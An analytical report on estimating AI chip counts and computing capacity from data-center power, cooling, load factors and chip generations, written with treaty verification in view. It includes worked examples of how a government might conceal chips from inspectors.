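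The survey in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) is a better guide to ordinary data centers than to the whole industry. It gives every site equal weight, so a company's server room counts as much as a gigawatt campus. Of the respondents, 53% ran data centers for their own company and 6% worked for cloud or hosting providers. About 40% of the sites had less than 3 MW of IT capacity.

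### Why dense racks need liquid

Air carries little heat for its volume. If air warms by 15°C on its way through a 10 kW rack, the fans have to move about 0.6 cubic meters per second. A 132 kW rack would need 7.3 cubic meters per second, a wind of roughly 20 km/h through an opening the size of a door. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per liter, so two liters per second would remove the same heat.

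Fans can cool a rack of four H100 servers, but the GB200 NVL72 needs liquid piped to metal plates on its chips. According to the International Energy Agency's summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. Liquid cooling is therefore good evidence of recent accelerators, but its absence doesn't rule out older ones. Even with liquid cooling, air removes 20% to 30% of the heat from the AI halls in Huawei's designs.

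### Signs that reach the outside

Nobody can see a rack from orbit, so an analyst has to look for the effects of density. The most useful is probably cooling capacity per square meter of floor. Three of Huawei's designs use a building of the same size, 1,176 square meters:

| Power per AI rack | AI racks | IT power | IT power per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kW | 48 | 2,616 kW | 2.2 kW |
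| 70 kW | 48 | 3,576 kW | 3.0 kW |
| 132 kW | 24 | 3,528 kW | 3.0 kW |

The first design has 66 racks, including those for network equipment. If they were all ordinary 5 kW racks, the building would need only 330 kW, or 0.3 kW per square meter. An operator would probably fit more than 66 ordinary racks into the space, but the building would still use noticeably less power per square meter than an AI hall.

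The other two designs are almost impossible to tell apart from outside. The 132 kW version has half as many AI racks and more network racks, so the building uses about the same power, and the outdoor cooling equipment is similar in size. An analyst could tell that the hall is dense but not which generation of racks it holds.

The analyst also has to measure floor area, not roof area. A four-story building full of ordinary servers has four times as much cooling per square meter of roof as a single-story building with the same equipment per floor, and could be mistaken for an AI hall in an overhead image.

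Outdoor pipes are weaker evidence, because many air-cooled halls also receive chilled water through pipes. The pipes that distinguish an AI hall run indoors to the racks, so a satellite could see them only if builders install them before the roof goes on. Building permits may help instead, because the structural plans for an AI hall should call for unusually strong floors. The IEA notes that a single AI rack can weigh more than a pickup truck.

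Orders for indoor cooling equipment would be more specific. Huawei's liquid-cooled halls use thermal management units, which pass heat from the racks' coolant to the building's water. The company's 15.2 MW design has 48 units that can each handle 360 kW, including 16 spares. An analyst who knew about the spares would calculate 11.5 MW of liquid cooling. Since liquid removes 70% of the heat in this design, the analyst would then estimate about 16.5 MW in the AI halls. The actual figure is 14 MW. Without knowing about the spares, the analyst would estimate 24.7 MW.

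Changes in electricity load may also help distinguish AI data centers. According to the IEA, their server load repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The IEA's *Energy and AI in East Asia* (2026) attributes sub-second swings to training in particular, while the load from answering users' requests follows the users' behavior. There is no obvious reason for a Bitcoin mine to produce either pattern. However, a meter that records 15-minute averages would miss the rapid swings, and operators are installing batteries that smooth them out before they reach the grid.

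### AI chips in ordinary-looking halls

Amazon's standard data centers are the best-known example of AI sites that can be mistaken for ordinary ones. They have no obvious outdoor fans, so an analyst who looked only for dense cooling equipment would misclassify them and leave all of their Trainium chips out of the estimate.

Older air-cooled AI rooms are harder to identify because they can have ordinary power density by every measure. A rack with a single eight-chip H100 server uses 10.2 kW, slightly less than the survey's average. Donnellan and colleagues found that 14% of sites had a typical density of 10–14 kW, and a room in that range could hold either databases or H100s.

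A government could deliberately use this layout to hide chips from a test based on density, for example by putting 20,000 H100s in 2,500 racks instead of 625. The extra floor space would cost little compared with the chips. Longer cables between servers would complicate training, but the chips would still work.

Even a correctly identified AI hall may have an AI share below 100%. The IEA describes training clusters as heavily based on GPUs, whereas halls that run finished models can combine GPUs with general-purpose processors and other chips.

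### Dense halls without AI chips

Cryptocurrency mines are the largest source of possible false positives. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts their consumption at 150 to 200 TWh a year, as much as the IEA's estimate for all AI-focused data centers. Mines have a dense, steady load and a lot of cooling equipment, and SatVu's thermal image of the Bitcoin mine in Rockdale shows the same kinds of warm equipment an AI site would have. Backup generators can help distinguish the two, because a mine loses only income when the power fails and so has little reason to buy generators. But the largest AI sites are also cutting back on generators, so this test is becoming less reliable.

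Scientific supercomputers can match AI halls in density and liquid cooling. Japan's Fugaku, for example, draws up to about 30 MW, is water-cooled and runs entirely on general-purpose processors. An analyst who mistook it for an AI cluster would count about 20,600 H100s that do not exist. Many other supercomputers contain GPUs, and an agreement would have to say whether chips used for climate models count. If they do, an analyst would be right to classify such a machine as an AI site when counting chips.

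Ordinary business computing is getting denser too. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 59% of respondents said enterprise applications such as databases drove the density of their site's densest racks, while 21% named training generative AI models and 21% named running them (respondents could choose several answers). Above 50 kW, AI training and scientific computing were the leading reasons. A 30 kW threshold therefore includes full H100 racks along with many business servers, and raising it to 50 kW excludes most of the business servers but also the H100 racks.

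A permit for "high-density" space is weak evidence of an AI hall because such space is common. Uptime Institute reports that 52% of survey respondents had built or upgraded high-density space in the previous 12 months.

No published study seems to have tested this kind of classification on buildings whose contents are known. Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier came close, but it measured how well the classifier found data centers, not how well it identified the ones that held accelerators. Even a low false-positive rate matters a great deal because AI sites are a minority. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centers, 50 of them for AI, and a classifier recognizes 90% of the AI sites while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 45 AI sites and about 48 ordinary ones, so more than half of the flagged sites would be ordinary data centers.

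### Estimates of the AI share

For a whole country, analysts usually skip the classification of buildings and estimate the AI share from shipments of chips or servers. The results vary widely:

| Area and year | AI electricity | Share of data-center electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2023 | 10–50 TWh | 5–15% | Review of published studies (Kamiya and Coroamă) |
| United States, 2023 | 40 TWh | 22% | AI servers (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) |
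| World, 2025 | 46–82 TWh | 10–17% of the IEA's total | Chip-packaging capacity (de Vries-Gao) |
| World, 2025 | 155 TWh | 32% | AI-focused data centers (IEA) |
| United States, 2025 | about 2% of all US electricity | about 40% | AI-focused data centers (Our World in Data, based on the IEA) |

The IEA's model, described in *Energy demand from AI*, starts from industry projections of server shipments and separates servers with accelerators from conventional ones. But the IEA's figure of 155 TWh refers to AI-focused data centers, and Our World in Data cautions that these are not always clearly distinct from other data centers. A count of AI-focused sites leaves out accelerators in ordinary data centers and may include other equipment at the AI sites.

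Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, started further back in the supply chain. w.media's *Measuring AI's power appetite 'bottom-up'* (2025) describes his method. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has a limited capacity for the packaging process that most advanced accelerators need. From that capacity, de Vries-Gao calculated how many accelerators NVIDIA and AMD could have produced in 2023 and 2024, and found that their combined rated power was 3.8 GW. Scaling up to everyone who used the process gave 6.7 GW. He then multiplied by 1.79 for the rest of the server, by 0.65 for the average load and by a PUE of 1.2:

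6.7 GW × 1.79 × 0.65 × 1.2 = 9.4 GW

The same calculation with 3.8 GW gives 5.3 GW, the lower end of his range. The range reflects uncertainty about whose chips to include, with the load and the PUE held fixed. The upper figure would be 7.2 GW if the average load were 50%, and 11.5 GW if it were 80%. His estimate also leaves out chips made during 2025, which probably explains much of the gap between it and the IEA's estimate.

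The Berkeley figure comes from Shehabi and colleagues (2024), whose work Kamiya and Coroamă summarize. Shehabi's team estimated the consumption of AI servers in the United States and projected that AI's share would rise from 22% in 2023 to between 50% and 55% in 2028. A straight line between those dates gives about 34% for 2025, reasonably close to the 40% implied by two rounded percentages from Our World in Data.

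Other estimates disagree much more. Kamiya and Coroamă list global figures for 2023 ranging from 12 TWh (Goldman Sachs) to 195 TWh (the research firm Gartner, which did not disclose its method). Goldman Sachs attributed 4 TWh to the United States, a tenth of the Berkeley estimate for the same year. Some studies count only NVIDIA's GPUs, others include every accelerator, and others may add general-purpose processors that run AI models. Kamiya and Coroamă also think that a 2024 IEA report and an article in *Nature* both mistook an earlier de Vries estimate of one year's growth in consumption for total consumption.

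Estimates of AI's share of data-center electricity consumption also go out of date quickly. The IEA reports that consumption grew 50% in 2025 at AI-focused data centers and 17% at all data centers. Calculating back from the IEA's figures gives an AI share of about 25% in 2024. An analyst who applied that share to the 2025 total would underestimate AI's consumption by more than a fifth.

The AI share and the total it is multiplied by must also cover the same kinds of site. The IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 excludes cryptocurrency mining, but S&P Global's 788 TWh includes it. Multiplying S&P's total by the IEA's AI share would give 252 TWh for AI, which is 62% too high.

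A more serious problem for checking a declaration is that most of these estimates of AI's share of electricity use are based on chip shipments. If smuggled chips were missing from the shipment data, the estimated share would be too low, and an inspector who applied it to a country's metered consumption would count too few chips. The result would look like an independent check based on electricity, but its most uncertain term would come from sales records. Applying the American share to China would avoid using Chinese sales data, but it would assume that the two countries divide their computing in the same way.

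### A mixed campus

Consider a campus with 200 MW of IT power in five buildings of 40 MW each. Two buildings have dense cooling equipment, and construction photographs show liquid pipes leading to the racks. One belongs to a web-hosting company whose equipment an inspector has seen. The other two are air-cooled, and nobody outside knows what they hold. If all the buildings are full, the AI share is between 40% and 80%:

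| AI share | AI power | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 40%: neither uncertain building holds accelerators | 80 MW | 55,000 |
| 60%: one of them does | 120 MW | 82,500 |
| 80%: both do | 160 MW | 110,000 |

A government could declare 60,000 H100s on this campus and hide another 50,000 without contradicting the evidence. Even the minimum of 55,000 holds only if the two liquid-cooled buildings are full of accelerators and don't house, for example, a conventional supercomputer.

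This calculation treats the 200 MW as exact. If it were estimated from cooling equipment, Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 would give a range of 143 to 280 MW. With an AI share of 40%, 143 MW would run 39,300 H100s. With a share of 80%, 280 MW would run 154,000, almost four times as many.

More precise power measurements would do little to narrow the range in the chip estimate caused by uncertainty about the AI share. Finding out what is in one of the uncertain buildings would halve that range, so an inspector should visit those buildings first.

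Separate meters could then track the AI share between visits. In the 15.2 MW design, Huawei gives the AI halls their own power distribution, while the ordinary racks share theirs with the cooling machinery. The ordinary racks account for a quarter of the racks but only 8% of the IT power, so metering the AI halls would give a much better estimate than counting racks. The inspector would still have to check periodically that nobody had moved accelerators into the ordinary racks.

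## How much power accelerators draw in training and inference

An inspector who meters the AI halls separately still has to convert megawatts into chips. The worked example uses the rated IT power of 1,454 W per H100, but chips seldom draw that much. The chip formula corrects for this with a load factor, which an outside analyst usually has to guess.

### Busy time, arithmetic and power

Operators often report GPU utilization, the share of time a chip is running at least one program. Engineers who train models care more about the share of peak arithmetic, which compares the calculations a chip performs each second with the maximum on its data sheet. The chip formula requires the share of rated power drawn, which can differ from both. For example, a chip waiting for data from its memory counts as busy but does little arithmetic, and it draws power between its idle and full levels.

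Confusing these percentages can cause large errors in an estimate. Suppose a building full of H100s uses 1 TWh a year, enough to run about 60,400 of them at rated power. The chips are busy 95% of the time, reach 40% of their peak arithmetic rate and draw 75% of their rated power. Dividing 60,400 by 75% gives the correct estimate of 80,500 chips. Dividing by 95% instead would give 63,600, and dividing by 40% would give 151,000.

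Software alone can greatly change how much power a chip draws. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested NVIDIA's B200 and B300, rated at 1,000 W and 1,100 W. The B300 drew 95% of its rated power with one image-recognition model but only 36% with another, even though the test gave it work continuously and kept all the data in its own memory. The second model consists of many small operations, and the chip sat idle between them. The power figures come from single runs and from one chip in each group of eight, but the gap is too large for normal variation to explain.

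### Measurements on H100 servers

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power draw of a whole server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). They trained ResNet, an image classifier, with two batch sizes (the number of images processed at once), then trained a language model based on Llama 2. They also ran stress tests designed to draw as much power as possible. NVIDIA rates the server at 10.2 kW.

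| Workload | Average GPU busy time | Median server power | Share of 10.2 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| ResNet, small batches | 36% | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| ResNet, large batches | 77% | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Llama 2 | 93% | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 100% | 7.97 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs and general-purpose processors | 100% | 8.43 kW | 83% |

Even in the heaviest stress test, the server drew much less than its rated power, probably because the rating allows for every component reaching its maximum at once. The processors, memory, network cards and fans rarely do this, so the accelerators can be close to their 700 W limit while the whole server draws 83% of its rating.

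Measurements from a single server are weak evidence of how much power a cluster draws, so Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, combined the three Brookhaven training runs with six benchmark runs from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company. Average power per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 kW across the runs. The largest run trained a version of GPT-3 on 512 H100s and averaged 7.67 kW per server, or 75% of the rating. Estimates based on rated power were wrong by 27% to 37%, while the team's statistical model was wrong by about 11%. Using that model requires the number of calculations each server performs per training step, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

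These are still small, short runs. The longest lasted 27 hours, while companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

The highest reading for any server was 8.76 kW, 86% of the rating. If no H100 server ever drew more, the 100 MW example building could run about 61,600 H100s instead of 52,900, and a metered average of 60 MW would imply at least 37,000 chips instead of 31,800. The higher minimum would help an inspector catch more false declarations, but it is less reliable because a server with different components or a heavier workload might exceed 8.76 kW.

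### The load of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips go through the same steps together. Each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange their results, update the model and start on the next batch.

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA (2025) report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that, during training, a GPU can draw close to its rated power while calculating and close to its idle power while exchanging results. Because the chips are synchronized, their power swings add up to tens of megawatts at the largest sites. In a recording from a large H100 cluster, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

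Average power draw depends on how long each phase lasts. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites profiling studies in which heavy computation took up 55% to 80% of each cycle. If a server drew its full rated power during that time and 18% for the rest, it would average between 63% and 84% of its rating. The 75% from the GPT-3 run is near the middle of that range.

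Longer drops occur when the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). During each checkpoint, computation mostly paused and power fell almost to the level of an idle GPU. A failed chip can cause a similar drop because the other chips have to wait for it. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that power can also fall steeply when a run ends if the operator has no other job queued.

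Brief changes in a site's power draw barely show up in utility meter records. If a 100 MW site drops to 30 MW for one minute during a checkpoint, its 15-minute average is still about 95 MW, so the record shows a high, nearly level load.

A cluster's load factor is lower over a year than during a training run. A cluster that trained at 75% of rated power for 90% of the year and drew 18% while idle for the rest would average 69% of rated power.

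### The load of inference

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and spends much of that phase reading the model from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts GPU power at 80–90% of the chip's rated power in the prompt phase and 40–60% during generation. A server usually handles many requests together, so the two phases overlap.

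Wang and colleagues found that a GPU's power draw also rises with the number of simultaneous requests until it reaches the chip's power limit, after which more requests only mean longer waits. Under continuous demand, power swung between the levels of the two phases without returning to idle.

Measurements from whole inference fleets are scarce. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two large public job datasets, one from the Shanghai AI Lab with 880,000 jobs and one from Alibaba covering 6,500 GPUs, but neither includes detailed power data.

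Wilkins and colleagues simulated the power draw of a data-center hall with 240 servers, each containing eight A100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. They measured servers under different loads, trained a model to reproduce the readings and applied it to the hall, with requests that followed one day of real traffic from a Microsoft coding service. At rated power the hall would have drawn 1.19 MW, including cooling. In the simulation its draw peaked at 0.75 MW in the afternoon and averaged 0.63 MW.

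Average power is 84% of the peak but 53% of rated power. Electricity companies normally calculate load factor from the peak, so an analyst could easily use 84% in the chip formula by mistake. They would then estimate from the hall's consumption that it has 151 servers instead of 240.

The low peak also makes a building's power capacity a less reliable guide to the most chips it could hold. In another simulation, Wilkins and colleagues filled a row of racks that had a 600 kW supply. Rated power would have allowed 23 racks, but 57 stayed within the limit. To run that many, an operator would need to be confident that demand would not surge on every server at once, or be able to cut power quickly if it did. An inspector should still not treat a ceiling based on rated power as a strict maximum for an inference site.

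The simulation is better evidence for the shape of the load than for an exact load factor, because it covers one day of traffic and one model on one type of chip. When the team tested its method on individual servers, the energy error was below 5% for most models but about 11% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

### Power limits at a 150 MW site

The best evidence from a large Blackwell site comes from Meta. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW cluster with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five of the company's traditional air-cooled buildings. Each GPU can draw up to 1,200 W, but Meta planned the site around a limit of 960 W per GPU and raised it to 1,020 W after measuring the racks.

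Meta chose a low power limit because the last few hundred watts add little performance. In its simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W cut power by 17% but performance by only 5%. The company can use the saved power to run more chips. During planning, Meta estimated that the site could power 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 W or 86,000 at 960 W. The final number of GPUs was slightly lower because of other constraints, such as the network switches.

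This site is a rare chance to check the chip formula, because its power and number of chips are both public. The 150 MW appears to be IT power, since it matches 60 main switchboards at 2.5 MW of IT power each, Meta's historical allowance. With Epoch AI's combined overhead of 1.74, each GPU accounts for 2,088 W at rated power, so the formula gives 71,800 GPUs, 13% below the actual number. For this cluster, Meta allowed 2.7 MW per switchboard, or 162 MW in total. Using that figure would raise the estimate to 77,600 GPUs and reduce the error to 7%.

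The formula also comes close to Meta's estimate for H100s. Meta calculated that the same 150 MW could power 108,000 of them, and the worked example's 1,454 W per chip gives 103,200. Meta's budget of 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s is 8.85 kW per server, close to the highest reading in Newkirk's data.

A government that lowered its chips' power limits to hide how many it had would lose little performance. Meta's simulations suggest that a GB200 limited to 900 W still delivers 88% of its full performance. Checking the limits during a visit would help only if the operator could not change them afterwards.

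### Deliberate smoothing

Rapid power swings can damage generators and disturb the grid, so operators try to smooth them. Choukse and colleagues compare three methods. First, software can give a chip meaningless calculations while it waits for the others. Second, the GB200 has a built-in setting that keeps its power above a chosen floor, which can be as high as 90% of its rated power. Third, operators can install energy storage in the racks, which charges while the chips exchange results and discharges while they calculate.

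The first two methods raise the load factor by using extra electricity. In a simulation based on the H100 recording, a floor of 90% increased energy use by 10.5%. An analyst who did not know about the floor would overestimate the number of chips by the same percentage. Storage wastes little energy, so it has much less effect on the estimate.

Meta uses software that constantly runs meaningless calculations on its GPUs and backs off when the training program needs the chip. These calculations can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, and they slow training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software completely removed the pulses that training caused in a large cluster's power draw. It could therefore hide from a power meter that the chips are training a model, but it would be a poor way to hide the chips themselves, because the extra power would make the site seem to have more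 of them.

### From a year's electricity to a number of chips

One TWh a year averages 114 MW, of which 87.8 MW is IT power at a PUE of 1.3. Dividing by 1,454 W and then by the load factor gives the number of H100s:

| Load factor | Basis | H100s per TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Rated power | 60,400 |
| 90% | Assumption for near-constant heavy use | 67,100 |
| 75% | GPT-3 training run (Newkirk and colleagues) | 80,500 |
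| 60% | Assumption for lighter or interrupted use | 100,700 |
| 53% | Simulated inference hall (Wilkins and colleagues) | 113,900 |
| 18% | Idle server (Latif and colleagues) | 335,500 |

A government with 101,000 H100s averaging 60% of their rated power could declare 67,000 and claim that they averaged 90%. Both accounts would fit the yearly electricity figure, and about 34,000 chips would go unnoticed. None of the training runs in the H100 studies averaged more than 76%, so an inspector would have good reason to question the 90%, but not enough evidence to reject it.

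The table applies one load factor to all the IT equipment, although switches and storage may draw nearly constant power. If the servers drew 60% of their rated power and everything else drew 100%, each H100 would account for 944 W, and the estimate would be 93,100 chips instead of 100,700. The choice of server load factor affects the estimate more.

Comparing worldwide estimates of AI chips' rated power and energy use does not give a reliable load factor. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at rated power, including cooling and other overheads, which would be 263 TWh over a full year. The IEA's figure for AI-focused data centers in 2025 is 155 TWh, or 59% as much. But many of the chips entered service during the year, and others run outside AI-focused sites.

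The operator's own records would be more useful. Meta's monitoring system can take readings from critical equipment every three seconds, and the load factor could be calculated directly from averages of such readings. An inspector would still need to check the sensors. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently gave readings higher than the racks' actual power use, and they corrected these readings using sensors on the electrical panels.

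### Recognizing a workload from its load

An inspector who could tell what the chips were doing could choose a load factor more easily. Scher and Thiergart suggest matching declared workloads to known patterns of chip activity. They are optimistic because earlier researchers had some success classifying supercomputer workloads, but they do not know how much a pattern would change if, for example, the same model ran on 128 chips instead of 16.

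Classifiers can already identify a single chip's type of workload well from its power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power of one NVIDIA H200 at 10 million samples per second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. Such tests matter for an agreement because a classifier that works on cooperative operators may fail on one who is trying to fool it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a dataset closer to this situation, in which training episodes are hidden inside declared inference.

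A probe on each chip would help enforce limits on training but would do little to help count chips, because an inspector who can attach a probe to a chip already knows the chip exists. To find undeclared chips, a classifier would have to use measurements of a whole building's electricity supply, which combines the loads of thousands of chips.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the building-level problem mathematically. It simulates a meter measuring one dominant training run alongside smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and a comparison site where inference replaces the dominant run. The smaller jobs' power draw fluctuates in the same frequency range as the main run's, so a detector could mistake one for the other. Success on simulated loads would not show how well the detector works at a real site. Even a detector that worked there would reveal only whether a site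 is training a model, not whether it has AI chips, because the comparison site is full of them too.

AI inference is probably harder than training to distinguish from ordinary computing. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), inference and ordinary computing both have smooth daily cycles because they respond to users. An hourly power record from an inference site could therefore look much like one from a web-hosting company. Training has a more distinctive pattern, but not always. Newkirk and colleagues found that training language models produced a load that alternated between high and low power, while training image classifiers produced a flat load like that of physics simulations.

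Fast meter data could therefore expose some false declarations. If a government declared a building to be an ordinary data center and its load pulsed by tens of megawatts every few seconds, an inspector would have strong grounds for a visit. A smooth load would be much weaker evidence that the building held no accelerators, because they could be running inference or the operator could be smoothing the load. Rack storage alone might remove the pulses, since *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that capacitor-based units can smooth changes lasting from milliseconds to seconds.

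## Chip generations and computing capacity per megawatt

The number of chips in a hall and their computing capacity both depend on the chip generation, so an inspector could not determine either from power use alone, even with an exact load factor. One megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s, 480 GB200 GPUs or 1,260 H20s, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export controls. The H20s provide only about 190 H100e of computing capacity, while the GB200s provide about 1,210.

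### Power and performance by chip

NVIDIA publishes power ratings for its chips. For other companies' chips, an analyst can divide a site's IT power by its number of chips where Epoch AI has estimated both. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, lists 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips on 210 MW of IT power at the Lake Mariner site, or 1,672 W per chip. Dividing by 1.14 removes the power used by equipment outside the servers and leaves 1,467 W. Dividing by the combined overhead of 1.74 instead gives about 960 W for the chip alone.

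Several of the performance figures below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which lists chip counts alongside their H100 equivalents (H100e). Power figures marked "about" are derived from Epoch AI's site estimates.

| Chip | Rated chip power | Server power per chip | 8-bit performance (H100e) | Chips per MW of IT power | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
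| NVIDIA A100 | 400 W | 813 W | 0.32 | 1,080 | 340 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 W | 1,275 W | 1 | 690 | 690 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 400 W | about 700 W | 0.15 | 1,260 | 190 |
| NVIDIA GB200 (per GPU) | 1,200 W | 1,840 W | 2.53 | 480 | 1,210 |
| Google TPU v7 | about 960 W | about 1,470 W | 2.33 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 500 W | about 760 W | 0.66 | 1,150 | 750 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | – | – | 0.34 | – | – |
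| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 790 W | about 1,210 W | 0.77 | 730 | 560 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | about 1,570 W | 0.5 | 560 | 270 |

The Trainium2 row combines Amazon's figure for the chip, about 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with Epoch AI's estimate that Amazon's New Carlisle site had 686,000 H100e on 910 MW before its October 2026 expansion. This assumes that the site held only Trainium2 chips at the time. The 910B's power is missing because the sites where Epoch AI lists that chip also hold other chips.

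The 910C row relies on Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an estimate for a site in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100e on 221 MW. It implies 1,380 W of IT power per chip. SemiAnalysis's figure for Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system works out to 1,456 W per chip, only about 6% more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per watt as the Huawei system. The table gives a ratio of 2.2, so the 910C row is probably about right.

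The 950DT is newer than the 910C but seems to provide less 8-bit computing per megawatt. Its row is based on a building that Epoch AI expects to open in 2028, with 75,600 chips on 135 MW. The chip count is based on 76% of the racks being in use. If 135 MW is enough for a full building, the 950DT provides closer to 360 H100e per megawatt, still well below the 910C's figure. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the chip's two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

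These ratios compare only peak 8-bit arithmetic. Running a trained model (inference) also depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the 950DT is comparable to the H100 on that measure. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at inference because of its memory speed. Counting H100e in an agreement would therefore understate how many users a country with many H20s could serve.

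### Sites with similar power and different capacity

Epoch AI's estimates for two Chinese sites show how much chip generation matters. Huawei's Horinger site has almost the same IT power as Alibaba's Zhangbei site but 2.5 times the computing capacity (*Huawei Horinger*; *Alibaba Zhangbei*). Epoch AI puts the Abilene site in Texas at more than a million H100 equivalents (*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*).

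| Site | Chips, according to Epoch AI | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 189 |
| Google Papillion | TPU v4, v5e, v5p | 237 MW | 101,000 | 426 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Google Omaha | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
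| Stargate Abilene | B200, B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Lake Mariner | TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1,395 |

Abilene has 6.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Zhangbei, and Lake Mariner has 7.4 times as much as Zhangbei. All of these numbers are estimates, including the power figures, which Epoch AI derived mainly from cooling equipment at Zhangbei and partly from company statements at Abilene.

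A world average of chips per megawatt would not help much in estimating individual sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100e worldwide, with a combined chip power of over 10 GW before overheads. Multiplying that power by 1.74 to include overheads gives an average of roughly 860 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that average, Zhangbei would have 146,000 H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the site.

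Google's two Nebraska sites come close to isolating the effect of the generation, because Epoch AI gives every building there the same 79 MW of IT power:

| Building | Opening date | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion 1 | January 2023 | 21,000 | 266 |
| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 506 |
| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 608 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,405 |
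| Omaha 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,848 |
| Omaha 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,076 |

The third Omaha building has more than five times the computing capacity of the first Papillion building on the same power. Epoch AI inferred which chips each building holds largely from its opening date, so this difference is not independent evidence of progress in chips.

A wrong guess about the chip generation can also produce a roughly correct chip count but a very inaccurate capacity estimate. TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia. At the rate Epoch AI projects for Horinger, these chips would need about 286 MW of IT power and provide roughly 81,000 H100e. An analyst who knew the power but assumed GB200s would estimate 137,000 chips, only 14% too low, and 346,000 H100e,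 more than four times the 81,000 H100e calculated above.

### A 100 MW hall

Consider a hall with 100 MW of IT power, full of chips running at their rated power:

| Contents | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s | 68,800 | 68,800 |
| All GB200s | 47,900 | 121,000 |
| Half the power for each | 58,300 | 95,000 |
| Equal numbers of each | 56,500 | 99,700 |

Replacing H100s with GB200s at the same total power reduces the number of chips by 30% and increases computing capacity by 76%. Describing a hall as half H100s and half GB200s is ambiguous, because a hall split evenly by power has more H100s than GB200s.

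A government could hide computing capacity without hiding any electricity use. Suppose it filled the 100 MW hall with GB200s but declared 68,800 H100s. The declared chips would outnumber the real ones and account for all the power, but the government would have concealed 52,000 H100e. An agreement that limited only the number of chips would not cover this extra capacity. Inspectors inside the hall would notice the substitution immediately because the two chips come in very different servers.

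### How quickly efficiency improves

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a megawatt provides twice as much computing after about two years. An analyst who assumed that a data hall's chips were two years newer than they are would overestimate the hall's computing capacity by about a factor of two. If an agreement limited sites by megawatts, the computing capacity it permitted would double about every two years unless the parties kept lowering the limit.

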